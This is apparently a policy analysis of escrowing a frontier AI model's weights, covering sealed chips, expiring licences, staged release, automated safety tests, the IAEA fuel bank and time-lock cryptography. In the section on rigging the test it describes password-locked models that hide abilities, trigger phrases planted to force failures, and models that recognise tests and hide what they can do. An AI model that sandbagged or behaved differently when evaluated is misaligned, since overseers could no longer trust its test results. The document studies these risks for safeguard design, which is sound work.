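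The module was far from finished when its designers described it in early 2025. Dalrymple divided the work into six smaller problems and said engineers had not fully solved all of them. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was technically feasible, but thought strong physical security and the necessary software could take several years to develop.

An escrow allows some time for this, because Bloc B would not need the chips until January 2030. The agreement would still have to state what happens if the chips are late. Bloc A has a strong reason to finish them on time if Bloc B would otherwise receive plain weights, but a reason to work slowly if Bloc B would have to wait.

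### Why the only reliable off-switch is a licence

Suppose the parties want to be able to stop the model after release. They can't rely on sending the chips a stop message, because the chips are in Bloc B's building and every message reaches them through Bloc B's cables. Bloc B could disconnect the cables or block that one message, and the chips would keep running.

For this reason Petrie and colleagues write that the only reliable remote off-switch is an *operating licence*, a signed permission that expires. Each chip would compare the expiry date with an internal clock and stop working when the licence ran out. Bloc B would gain nothing by blocking messages, because it would need to receive the next licence to keep its chips running.

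The length of the licence determines how quickly a stop can take effect. Petrie and colleagues give three months as an example of how often a chip might have to install an update. With licences of that length, Bloc B could keep using a dangerous model for almost three months if the danger was discovered just after a renewal. With ten-minute licences, the model would stop almost immediately, but a damaged cable or a cyberattack on the issuer could also stop it.

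A licence that expires lets whoever renews it decide again whether Bloc B keeps access. Bloc A might break its word only once if it is releasing plain weights, but with three-month licences Bloc B would need 40 renewals over ten years. If each renewal had a 2% chance of failing, whether through a technical fault, an honest mistake or a political dispute, Bloc B would have about a 45% chance of getting through the decade without an interruption. Each renewal would also be a chance to demand something new from Bloc B. If a majority of several governments could renew the licence, no single government could block it, but a majority could still refuse the next renewal.

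Petrie and colleagues propose a partial remedy called a *baseline ruleset*, a short list of things a chip can always do, even after its licence expires. They compare it to a bill of rights. The ruleset could allow any computation on a group of chips that is too small to be dangerous and has only a slow connection to the outside. It could also include *irrevocably allowed workloads*, such as running one named model with specified safeguards.

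This would suit an escrow well. Bloc B's chips could need a licence to train models or run new ones, but have permanent permission to run the escrowed model. If the issuer refused to renew the licence, Bloc B could no longer develop AI on those chips, but could still run the model it had waited for.

A permanent permission has the same weakness as a chip without compulsory updates, because nobody can reliably fix a loophole later. Petrie and colleagues also warn that a model's full danger may not become clear until long after people start using it. The parties would have to settle any doubts before signing, so they would still have to decide in January 2030 whether anyone could stop the release.

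### What a three-year-old model is worth

A model in escrow stays the same for three years while other models improve. AISI measures AI's hacking ability by how long a human expert would need for the hardest tasks that a model can complete with 80% reliability. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this time was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. The table shows what each rate would mean for an escrowed model that was at the frontier on the day of deposit.

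| Age of the model at release | Length of tasks the newest models could handle, compared with the escrowed one (doubling every 8 months) | The same, doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
| 36 months | 23 times | 202 times |

Three years is a long time to extend such a trend, and the estimates cover only hacking. But progress in 2026 gives no reason to expect slower ageing. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into a better protected network whose designers had not deliberately planted a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that both succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.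 AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests.

Bloc B would also compare the deposit with models it could download for free. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for the best American one, Amazon's Ergo.

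The gap in hacking skills is larger. AISI found in July that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier, although AISI considers this weaker evidence because it had fewer such simulations. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for the newer GLM-5.3.

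If these gaps persist, open-weight models will match the model deposited in January 2027 by about April 2027 on Raschka's general measure and by about August on hacking, and anyone will be able to download them. Bloc B would then wait another 29 to 33 months for something it could already have, so it should not sign on those terms. The agreement itself might change this, though, if Bloc B were China. Chinese labs make the best open-weight models, so there would be fewer free alternatives if those labs stopped frontier training. Bloc A could further protect the deposit's value by restricting what its own companies publish.

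The deposit would also become less dangerous with age, though perhaps more slowly. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. With three years and much better models, defenders could find and repair many of the software flaws that the escrowed model could discover. But an attack like the one on Firefox starts from new fixes, so an old model could still carry it out wherever users receive updates slowly. Biological dangers may also last longer, because protection against them depends on physical measures such as vaccines and screening orders for synthetic DNA. But if equivalent models were freely available, releasing this one would add little danger of any kind.

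This changes the ratio of harm to benefit. Suppose that when Bloc A makes the deposit, the harm from a dangerous model is 20 times the benefit of release. If the benefit then falls to an eighth of its original value while the harm only halves, the harm becomes 80 times the benefit. With a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, the expected harm would be four times the benefit, so the parties would be better off cancelling the release and compensating Bloc B in some other way.

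Promising whatever model is best in January 2030 would avoid the loss of value. But Bloc A cannot deposit a model that does not exist yet, so Bloc B would have only Bloc A's promise until then. Bloc A could also keep its strongest model secret and hand over the second best. Raschka notes that labs' private models may have earlier reached the scores he measured. The newest model would also be the most dangerous to release, because testers would have had little time to examine it and defenders no time to prepare. Bloc A would also lose more by delivering it, so it would have a stronger motive to find a reason to stop the release.

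As a compromise, Bloc A could deposit each new frontier model as soon as Bloc A starts using it, and the escrow could release whichever one has reached an agreed age. In January 2030, a 12-month-old model would lag far less than a 36-month-old one, and the parties would have had a year to study it. But at today's gaps between frontier and open-weight models, even the 12-month-old model would be worse than what Bloc B could download for free. To be better, the escrowed model would have to be less than about three months old for general ability, or less than four to seven months old for hacking. If only American open-weight models remained available, the limit for general ability would be nearer to six months.

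To enforce this kind of continuous sharing, Dalrymple suggests that chips could keep a powerful new model unusable by anyone, including its developer, until the developer had shared it with every party to the agreement. Aarne and Petrie think this rule would be technically difficult without a trusted third party as an escrow provider, and expect states to rely on ordinary diplomatic pressure instead. The rule also would not affect a model that Bloc A had trained on chips outside the system.

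### Releasing the model in stages

Bloc A could also release the model gradually. Bloc B might start with monitored remote access, then use the model privately on a few thousand sealed chips, then on more, and receive the plain weights last or not at all. A danger discovered early would do less harm, because fewer people could use the model and they could do less with it.

AI companies already do something similar. Harvey (2026) reports in *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* that Anthropic first gave its Mythos models only to selected partners because of the models' hacking abilities, and later released Fable 5 as the first model of that class for ordinary users. But a trial reveals problems only in the version people are trying. The partners' Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so their work with it could not show how well Fable 5's safeguards would hold.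 Özcan and colleagues recommend stricter release conditions for more capable models, with some weights available only to verified users for approved purposes.

The value of a trial depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous. In this illustration, the harm is again 20 times the benefit *B*, and the trial catches three in five dangerous models, exposes the world to a twentieth of the full harm, and reduces the model's value by a tenth through delay. Nobody wrongly stops a safe model. If the chance of danger is 5%, an immediate release has an expected value of zero, while a staged one is worth about 0.44*B*. If the chance is 1%, the values are 0.80*B* and 0.81*B*, so the trial's benefit barely exceeds the loss from delay.

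Releasing a model in stages produces information only if somebody can see what happens. During private use, only Bloc B would know what the model was doing. If its scientists found that the model could help make a biological weapon, they might keep quiet to receive the next stage, or because they wanted the weapon. Bloc A would still learn from using its own copy, but it could do that without stages.

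The parties could solve much of this problem by holding the monitored stage before the release date. From January 2029, Bloc B's scientists could spend a year testing the model on servers at a neutral site, without using it for any other work. This would not delay the release. If the agreement provided for plain weights at the end, testers could also retrain a copy for malicious tasks to see how dangerous it became, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss before publishing it.

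After the release date, the order of the stages matters more to Bloc B than their number. Suppose private use on sealed chips is worth 0.6*B* to Bloc B, plain weights would add 0.4*B*, and it gives up 0.5*B* by restraining itself. If Bloc B receives the private use first and nobody can revoke it, it still gains 0.1*B* overall even if Bloc A blocks the weights forever. The parties could then put a fairly strict override on the weights without making the agreement worthless to Bloc B.

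Aarne and Petrie describe a kind of rule, which they call a *ratchet*, that could enforce this on the chips. It allows a chip's rules to become more permissive but never more restrictive. The designers can achieve this just by making updates optional, since an owner will install only those that benefit it. Bloc A could start with a low limit on use, then raise it or allow some retraining as confidence grew. If it later discovered a danger, it could withhold further permissions but not take back those it had already given.

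In the invented case, after a year of monitored testing, Bloc B's scientists would know the model well when the warning came in December 2029. They could try to reproduce the finding behind the warning on the neutral servers before the release was due.

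## Writing the condition for release

If Bloc B's scientists do reproduce the finding in December 2029, the result will affect the release only if the agreement provides for it. The agreement could do this by making safety part of the release condition. A model that fails the safety check then never meets the condition, so nobody needs an override, and Bloc B can read in 2027 exactly what would prevent it from receiving the model. But the parties must decide in 2027 what will count as dangerous in 2030.

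### Who has to prove what

The table compares four possible conditions.

| Release condition | Who has to prove something | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| The date alone | Nobody | Release |
| The date, plus a passed safety test | Whoever wants the release must obtain a pass | No release |
| The date, unless a named body has certified a danger | Whoever alleges the danger | Release |
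| Comparable models are freely available | Whoever wants the release must show that a match exists | No release |

If the only condition for release is a date, the parties have to finish all their safety work before they sign, and the December report would not affect the release. That is acceptable only if any danger is unlikely and would be fairly mild.

Adding a safety test puts the burden on Bloc B, even though only Bloc A can examine the model freely. Bloc A can also block the release by stalling, for example by arguing about the choice of laboratory or delivering the test chips late. The agreement could treat a missing result as a pass after 60 days, but then Bloc B would gain from sabotaging the test. A compromise would be to give Bloc B private use of the model on sealed chips if there is no result by the deadline. This would reduce, but not eliminate, what each side gains from obstruction.

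If the model is released unless a named body has certified a danger, Bloc A has to persuade that body with its evidence before 1 January 2030. This is close to an override, and choosing the members and how many must agree is just as hard. The difference is that the model is released if the body does nothing, which favours Bloc B. A claim about biological weapons made a month before the deadline would leave the body very little time to check it. A closing date for allegations, such as 1 October 2029, would prevent last-minute claims, but the body would then have to ignore a real danger discovered in November.

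The UN Security Council used a condition like this for Iran, with a very low burden of proof. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the council's remaining measures against Iran were due to end on 18 October 2025. On 28 August, France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice that they were starting the procedure to restore sanctions (Hiroshima Prefecture, 2026). They did not have to convince a neutral body first. Their notice started a 30-day clock, after which the old sanctions would return unless the council voted to prevent it. Two draft resolutions, one from South Korea and one from China and Russia, failed in September, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, three weeks before the measures were due to end. The three governments had serious complaints about Iran's openness to inspectors, so blocking the expiry may have been justified. Still, Iran could not rely on the date, because an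 interested party could override it by giving notice.

The remaining option is to release the model once anyone can download one that is just as capable. On current trends that would happen within months, so release on this condition would be a poor reward for three years of restraint. The condition works better as an exception to the others, so that a failed test does not block the release if a downloadable model is just as dangerous.

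The parties would have to define "comparable" carefully. *Beyond the Binary* describes a case from 2025 in which Anthropic warned that its Claude Opus 4 model might pose a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The open-weight DeepSeek R1 then outscored it on general benchmarks, but those benchmarks did not quite measure the risk Anthropic had warned about. The release condition should therefore depend on how models compare in the specific dangerous ability, not on their average scores.

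Governments can also influence when this condition is met. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was debating how to respond to China's rapidly improving open-weight models. White House adviser David Sacks had championed open weights, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that such models become harder to control as they improve. If Bloc A restricted open-weight models, it would also postpone its own obligation to Bloc B. Bloc B could try to bring that obligation forward by encouraging a friendly company to publish an open-weight model.

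### A test that releases the key by itself

An automated test could decide the matter without a committee. It would run on sealed chips like those that Petrie and colleagues propose, in these steps:

1. In January 2027 the parties agree on a test program, a pass mark and a *hash* of the deposited weights. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and changing the file changes the number.
2. Bloc B stores the encrypted weights, and the custodian guards the key.
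3. On 1 January 2030, a group of sealed chips proves to the custodian's key server that it is running the agreed program. This proof, called *attestation*, is a statement that the hardware signs with a secret key of its own.
4. The server sends the decryption key into the sealed chips, where no person can read it.
5. The chips decrypt the weights and check the hash, so Bloc A cannot have substituted another model.
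6. The program puts its questions to the model, scores the answers and compares the total with the pass mark.
7. If the model passes, the chips encrypt the key so that only Bloc B can read it, and send it out. If the model fails, they report the failure and erase the key.

Petrie and colleagues point out that such a test can hide the weights from the people who wrote the questions and the questions from the developer. Researchers have already built a prototype of this kind of private testing using existing security features.

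The method needs a rule that a computer can apply, such as "fewer than 20% correct answers on these 500 questions". Petrie and colleagues doubt that engineers can define every notion of a "safe" model so precisely. Where engineers cannot, the release could depend on the judgement of a human inspector, who would study the records in a controlled room and leave with only what they remember. An AI agent might one day do the same job.

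Even an honestly run test is sometimes wrong. Suppose again that the model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and that the test fails four in five dangerous models but also one in ten safe ones. A pass would reduce the chance of danger to about 1.2%. However, about 70% of the models that failed would be safe, so Bloc B would have good reason to contest a failure.

Both sides might therefore want to repeat the test. If each run used fresh questions and the results were independent, a dangerous model would pass at least one of five runs about 67% of the time. A safe model would fail at least one of the five about 41% of the time, which would block release if a single failure were enough. So the agreement has to fix in advance the number of runs and how to combine their results.

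### The Weight Custody Manifest

Early software for releasing the key already exists. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI inside protected hardware, published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open format in which a developer can specify where its encrypted weights may be unlocked. The format is for customers who want to run a valuable model on their own machines (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

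The manifest is a signed file that identifies the weights and lists the approved programs. To get the key, a machine requests a single-use challenge from a key server, then returns an attestation that covers the challenge, its hardware and the program it is running. The server checks that the signatures are valid, the attestation is recent and the credentials have not been revoked, then encrypts the key so that only that machine can decrypt it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, describes a trial in which the server released a key to the approved program and withheld it from a modified one.

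An escrow could name the safety test as the only approved program. The manifest would then cover steps 3 and 4 above, but it is not a check on the model itself. Approving a program also does not make it safe. Siddique warns that an approved program with a function for exporting the weights will still have that function after approval. Both blocs would need to read the code closely before signing.

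They would also have to adapt the format. The developer and the custodian now sign the policy, so Bloc B would need to become a third signatory. Machines that hold a key must keep renewing their permission and wipe the key if the permission lapses, which amounts to an operating licence.

There is little public evidence so far that the system is secure. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 chip and on protected AMD and Intel servers. But as Pogorelec reports, the public demonstration runs the key server and the requesting program together on an ordinary computer, with synthetic hardware evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 public test cases check the protocol's logic but skip the cryptographic verification of the AI chip.

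Pogorelec also notes that a valid signature cannot show whether an attacker has extracted the signing key from the hardware, and that physical attacks on such chips are well documented. Bloc B would have three years and a state's resources to attempt one. A single extracted key might let it impersonate the sealed test machine in step 3, receive the decryption key and skip the test.

### Writing the test, changing it and rigging it

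Bloc A has an advantage in negotiating the test because it keeps a copy of the model. It can try out every proposed question and argue for the ones the model fails. A neutral author could prevent this by keeping the questions secret from both sides until the test. The author could also publish a hash of the questions in advance, so both sides could check afterwards that nobody had changed them.

Bloc A could also rig the model before depositing it. It might train a harmless model to give alarming answers to a phrase Bloc A expects in the test, so that the model fails. Or it could train the model to hide its best abilities from anyone without a password. That model would pass the safety test but be nearly useless to Bloc B, so Bloc B should also insist on a minimum score for useful work. Petrie and colleagues think their chips could plausibly verify that a developer has not trained a model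 to underperform, but that doing so without exposing private details would be very difficult.

Bloc B has fewer opportunities, since it never handles the unencrypted model before the release. But it could push for an easy test or bribe the author.

If Bloc B will receive plain weights, the test has to measure what the model can do after someone deliberately retrains it. *Beyond the Binary* cites research showing that even well-meaning users can weaken a model's safety training when they adapt it to a harmless task, and that standard tests often miss the change. Testing for abilities creates a conflict, because some dangerous abilities are also valuable. A model that is very good at finding software flaws is worth more to Bloc B and more likely to fail the test.

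Honest experts may also disagree about what to test. *Beyond the Binary* compares two American reports on AI and biological weapons. The National Academies of Sciences focused on specialised design tools and found that these tools could not yet create a pandemic pathogen on their own. The RAND Corporation looked mainly at general-purpose models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert performance in biology. Both agreed that making such a weapon still required considerable expertise, but tests based on the two reports would be very different.

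AISI reported in December 2026 that recent models often suspect they are being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use, or hide what it can do. If the test therefore caught only one in five dangerous models instead of four in five, the chance of danger after a pass would be about 4.5%, barely below the 5% before the test. A condition fixed in January 2027 would rely on that year's methods for dealing with this problem. The parties would have to accept the result in 2030 even if researchers had since shown that those methods did not work.

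The parties will therefore want to update the test, but whoever can update it can also decide whether the model passes. Requiring both blocs to approve each change would protect them from each other, but either could insist on keeping an outdated test. A better arrangement might let the neutral author replace questions until January 2029, but not change the list of dangers or the pass mark. The author would also have to try each new version on other models. Old models that both blocs consider harmless should pass, and models the author has trained to hide a dangerous ability should fail. These trials would expose crude attempts to make the test too strict or too lenient, but they could not guarantee that the test would catch a danger nobody had thought of.

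### Allowing more than two outcomes

With a single pass mark, one test question could decide whether Bloc B receives everything or nothing. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiered access to open-weight models, with the degree of access depending on how safe the developer has shown its model to be. The developer should publish the weights only if it can show, with credible evidence, that the risks are manageable.

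Government AI safety institutes would take the lead in setting the risk thresholds and documenting the test methods. They could ask for a *safety case*, a structured argument linking precise safety claims to evidence. Most models might remain open to everyone. If a scientifically useful model exceeded the threshold, only approved researchers could download it, much as medical databases such as the UK Biobank restrict access to sensitive data. Others could work with it in a closed environment without seeing the weights. The proposal allows for the possibility that some future models will be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

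An escrow could adapt this by releasing plain weights after a good result, allowing private use on sealed chips after a middling one, and paying money after a bad one. Both sides would then have less reason to fight over a borderline score. But the proposal deals with developers that owe the public nothing, whereas Bloc B has held back for three years in exchange for its model. If Bloc B gave up half of what the model is worth by holding back, the payment after a bad result would have to cover that half, or Bloc B would risk a loss by signing.

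The blocs would also have to set the thresholds themselves. *Beyond the Binary* found no commonly adopted standard in 2025 for deciding when a developer should release an advanced model's weights, and it considers formal international standard-setting too slow for AI. It suggests that the institutes coordinate in the meantime, but notes their priorities differ.

### The uranium bank in Kazakhstan

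The closest working precedent is a store of reactor fuel. Most countries with nuclear power buy enriched uranium abroad, and some fear that a supplier will cut them off for political reasons. They may respond by building their own enrichment plants, which could also make material for bombs. To give countries less reason to build such plants, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Kazakhstan. The IAEA completed the stock in December 2019, with 90 tonnes, typically enough to fill the core of one large reactor.

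A member state that wants some of this uranium must meet five criteria, according to the IAEA:

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to one of its nuclear power plants.
- It cannot get the uranium on the market, from another state or in any other way.
- The agency's latest report on safeguards, the inspections and accounting that guard against military use, found no diversion of the state's declared nuclear material.
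- The agency's Board of Governors is not considering any safeguards issue in that state.
- The state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement that will cover the uranium.

The agency's Director General decides whether a request meets the criteria and keeps the Board informed. The state must also pay the full cost of restocking and agree to use the uranium only as fuel for a power reactor. The state asking for fuel must therefore show that it qualifies, and it gets no fuel if nobody acts.

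These criteria concern the state's situation and conduct, not the properties of the uranium. Nobody expects to discover new dangerous properties in low-enriched uranium. So the bank is a better guide for checking whether Bloc B has kept its promise not to train frontier models than for checking whether the escrowed model is safe.

Even these fairly concrete criteria leave room for judgement. In *Assurance of Nuclear Fuel Supply*, Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the agency's safeguards department, doubted that the Director General could determine why a supply had failed. The agency does not know the terms of commercial fuel contracts, and disputes about them typically go to three arbitrators, who can take months or years. Goldschmidt also found loopholes in the draft. For instance, a state caught with secret nuclear material could still qualify because it had not diverted any *declared*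 material.

The present criteria close some of these gaps. They require a comprehensive safeguards agreement, whereas the draft accepted narrower ones, and they disqualify a state if any safeguards issue concerning it is before the Board, even without a specific report. Critics had time to find the loopholes because the bank did not yet exist. If programmers had written the draft into a self-executing release, nobody could have stopped a state from using a loophole.

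The rule about open safeguards issues lets an unproven accusation block the fuel. Cole Harvey's *From Theory to Reality* argues that the Board's 35 member states could reject a spurious accusation by majority vote. But the accused state needs that majority, and its suppliers may sit on the Board. John Ritch, then head of the World Nuclear Association, made a related objection in World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank*. He said nobody had explained why a country unfairly denied fuel by other governments would turn to those same governments for it through the agency. Bloc B should ask the same question about any custodian that Bloc A's allies control.

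According to Rauf (2015), some supplier states also suggested that the agency should need their consent before passing on uranium they had sold to it. The agency's staff objected because a state cannot count on fuel that the supplier can still withhold. Rauf urged suppliers to give up these consent rights, known as "flags". If depositors could veto releases from an AI escrow, recipients could not count on getting the capabilities held in it.

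In 2011 the Board also approved a British plan that relies on a supplier's promise instead of a store of uranium. A supplier government legally commits to issue export licences once the Director General certifies that the buyer meets similar conditions. Harvey acknowledges that the supplier could still refuse and that no court could punish it, although the refusal would look plainly political. The supplier has already handed over the bank's uranium, but it still has to reach the buyer. Rauf notes that Kazakhstan is landlocked and that the route to the nearest seaport runs through Russia for thousands of kilometres. Russia has agreed to let the uranium through without interference. A decryption key is much easier to deliver, since the custodian could send copies by several routes.

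No state is known to have drawn on the bank. The plant's operator has said nobody had requested the uranium since the bank opened in December 2019, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Offers the IAEA a Practical Option on Iran* (2026) still put the stock at 90 tonnes in May 2026. Ulba Metallurgical Plant's *Mission complete* (2025) reports that an IAEA team approved the bank's safety and physical security in September 2025, but that review did not test a release. The lack of requests may only mean that the commercial market works well. Nobody yet knows how the Director General would handle a request from a state that a powerful supplier wanted to punish.

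## Building a release that needs no one's consent

A state that wants fuel from the uranium bank has to wait for the Director General to approve its request. A self-executing release would not need an official's approval. Once Bloc A had made the deposit, the model would reach Bloc B on 1 January 2030 even if everyone in Bloc A had changed their minds.

Each method below is meant to control when Bloc B gets the decryption key, which is only a few hundred bits long. The encrypted weights should already be in Bloc B's own data centre, because anyone else storing them could refuse to hand them over, however well the key was protected.

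### Time-lock puzzles

The only method with no keyholders comes from *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996). It hides the key behind a calculation that takes a chosen length of time. Bloc B would start the calculation in January 2027 and get the key in January 2030.

An ordinary guessing game would not work. Bloc A could choose a key so short that one machine would need three years to try every possibility, but a thousand machines could split the possibilities between them and finish in about a day. The calculation has to consist of steps that a computer can only do in order. Rivest and colleagues use repeated squaring:

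1. Bloc A picks two large secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and multiplies them to get *n*.
2. It estimates *S*, the number of squarings that Bloc B's machine can do per second, and sets *t* = *TS*, where *T* is the delay in seconds.
3. It picks a number *a* and hides the key *K* by publishing *K* + *a*^(2^*t*) mod *n*. "Mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*.
4. It publishes *n*, *a* and *t*, and erases *p* and *q*.

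To recover *K*, Bloc B has to compute *a*^(2^*t*) mod *n*. It squares *a* and takes the remainder after dividing by *n*, then repeats this on each result until it has done *t* squarings. Rivest and colleagues point out that splitting the work between machines wouldn't save time, because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

Bloc A can create the puzzle quickly because it knows the primes. It calculates *e* = 2^*t* mod (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), and then *a*^*e* mod *n*, which gives the same answer as Bloc B's repeated squaring. For example, take *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *a* = 2 and *t* = 10, which makes *n* = 77. Bloc B starts with 2, squares ten times modulo 77, and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. Bloc A divides 2^10, which is 1,024, by 6 × 10 = 60, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates the answer as 2^4 = 16. With such small primes the sequence soon repeats itself, which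 would help Bloc B. With primes hundreds of digits long, Bloc B can't rely on this repetition, and Bloc A's shortcut still takes only moments.

Nobody has proved that this work can't be split among processors. Rivest and colleagues wrote that they knew of no obvious way to split it on a large scale. *Time-Lock Puzzles from Randomized Encodings* (Bitansky, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2015) sets out the formal goal that the answer should stay hidden even from an opponent with a great many processors.

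### How LCS35 opened 15 years early

In April 1999 Rivest set a public puzzle called LCS35 for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. Whoever solved it would open a time capsule, and he wanted that to take about 35 years. He later explained his estimate in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*. A computer in 1999 could do about 3,000 squarings per second. He expected speeds to grow by 22% a year until 2012 and by 7.5% a year after that, which would make computers about 65 times faster by 2034. A solver who started immediately and kept upgrading to faster computers would need 35 years to do roughly 80 trillion squarings.

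Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, finished in April 2019, 15 years earlier than Rivest had forecast. According to Rivest (2019), in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, the computation took three years and three months. MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* adds that Fabrot used an Intel processor of the kind found in home computers. That is about 780,000 squarings per second, four times the speed Rivest had forecast for 2034. The forecast was off by more than 15 years of computing time, because it assumed a solver who began in 1999, and Fabrot began nearly 17 years later.

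A second team, Cryptophage, solved the puzzle in May 2019 after only two months of computation. The team used a new squaring method on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure for one task. Neither solver found a way to skip any squarings. Rivest told MIT CSAIL that the resources needed for each squaring had fallen much further than he predicted.

The difference in speed between the two solvers is a serious problem for an escrow. In 1996 Rivest and colleagues expected intelligence agencies' computers to be only slightly faster than ordinary consumers', yet Cryptophage's FPGA was about 20 times faster than Fabrot's processor. A puzzle that took the processor three years would take the FPGA less than two months. If Bloc A instead designed the puzzle to take the FPGA three years, the processor would need about 60 years. Bloc A would have to guess how fast a chip Bloc B could build in secret,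 and Bloc B might find that it had agreed to wait much longer than three years.

Even the designers of time-lock puzzles find it hard to predict how long one will last. In 2019 Rivest set a replacement for LCS35. MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* gives an expected solving time of at least 15 years for the new puzzle, while Rivest gave a target of 50 years in the talk. In 1996, Rivest and colleagues had suggested that the method was best for delays of less than a month.

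Once Bloc B has the puzzle, Bloc A would have to destroy every copy of it or every copy of the encrypted weights to cancel the release, and Bloc B could keep copies at dozens of sites. Bloc A could delay the release by sabotaging the computers doing the squaring, but Bloc B could run the same calculation in several places and save its progress. But anyone who obtained the secret primes could open the puzzle immediately, as could anyone with a quantum computer powerful enough to work them out from *n*.

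A puzzle also can't make release depend on what anyone does in the meantime. It would open even if Bloc B had been secretly training frontier models since 2027, or if the deposited model had failed every safety test.

### Key shares held by custodians

Where the exact date matters, Rivest and colleagues recommend using trusted agents. Bloc A could split the key among five custodians, with standing instructions to give their shares to Bloc B on 1 January 2030. Any three shares would be enough to reconstruct the key.

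Rivest and colleagues suggest splitting the key by a method that Shamir published in 1979. Bloc A chooses two random numbers, *b* and *c*, and forms the curve

*f*(*x*) = *K* + *bx* + *cx*² mod *P*,

where *P* is a prime number larger than the key. The custodians receive *f*(1), *f*(2), *f*(3), *f*(4) and *f*(5). Three points fix a curve of this kind, so any three custodians can work out *K*, which is the value of the curve at *x* = 0.

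Suppose that the key is 7, *b* is 3, *c* is 2 and *P* is 31. The five shares are then 12, 21, 3, 20 and 10. The first three custodians can recover the key from the formula

*K* = 3*f*(1) − 3*f*(2) + *f*(3) mod 31.

This gives 36 − 63 + 3 = −24, and adding 31 gives 7. If only the first two custodians meet, they know that *K* = *f*(3) − 27 mod 31. The missing share could be any number from 0 to 30, and each would give a different key, so they have learned nothing about the key. A real key would be far too long to guess.

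The mathematics prevents two dishonest custodians from reconstructing the key, but three could hand it over in 2028. Three could also block the release by refusing to act, since the other two shares can't reconstruct the key. In general, if the key needs *k* of *n* shares, any *k* custodians can release it early and any *n* − *k* + 1 can stop it. Even if the custodians' instructions are legally binding, a court or government in their own country could order them to ignore those instructions, much as the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5.

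Custodians can also stop a release by accident. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the professional body for cryptographers, ran an election in which three trustees each held part of the decryption key. Decryption required all three parts, so that no two trustees could together learn how individuals had voted. Schneier (2025) reported in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that one trustee permanently lost his part and the association had to void the election. It required only two of the three parts for the new vote and, according to Turner, also promised clearer written procedures.

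An association can repeat an election, but if Bloc B's custodians lost three shares, only Bloc A would have another copy of the key, and Bloc B would need Bloc A's consent after all.

Bloc B should also have a way to verify that the shares unlock the right model. Rivest and colleagues point out that custodians could prove they hold consistent shares of a key even if the file it unlocks is junk. In principle, Bloc A could prove mathematically what the file contains without revealing it, but Rivest and colleagues describe this as difficult. A test on sealed chips before the deposit might be more practical.

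### Encryption to a future date

Custodians who know what they are guarding are easier to bribe or threaten. Rivest and colleagues therefore also described agents that never receive the depositor's secrets. Each agent would regularly publish a new secret of its own, and anyone could encrypt a message that one of these future secrets would unlock.

A public service now works in a similar way. The drand network publishes random numbers for uses such as lotteries and blockchains. Its computers, or nodes, are run by companies, universities and foundations known together as the League of Entropy. *tlock*, by Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler, shows how to use the network's output to lock a message until a chosen time, without changing what the network does.

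Each node holds a share of a secret number *s*, and nobody has ever had the whole number. The nodes publish *P* = *sG*, where *G* is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by *s* is easy, but no ordinary computer can feasibly work backwards from *P* to *s*. The network divides time into numbered rounds. When round *r* arrives, enough nodes use their shares to jointly publish the signature *sH*(*r*), where *H* turns the round number into another point on the curve.

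tlock depends on a function called a pairing, written *e*, which has the property that *e*(*xG*, *yQ*) = *e*(*G*, *Q*)^(*xy*). To lock the key in 2027, Bloc A picks a secret random number *z*, publishes *U* = *zG*, and scrambles the key using

*e*(*P*, *H*(*r*))^*z*.

In 2030 Bloc B takes the new signature and calculates

*e*(*U*, *sH*(*r*)).

Both expressions equal *e*(*G*, *H*(*r*))^(*sz*), so Bloc B can now unscramble the key. Bloc A could calculate this value three years early because it knew *z*. Bloc B knows neither *z* nor *s*, so it has to wait for the signature.

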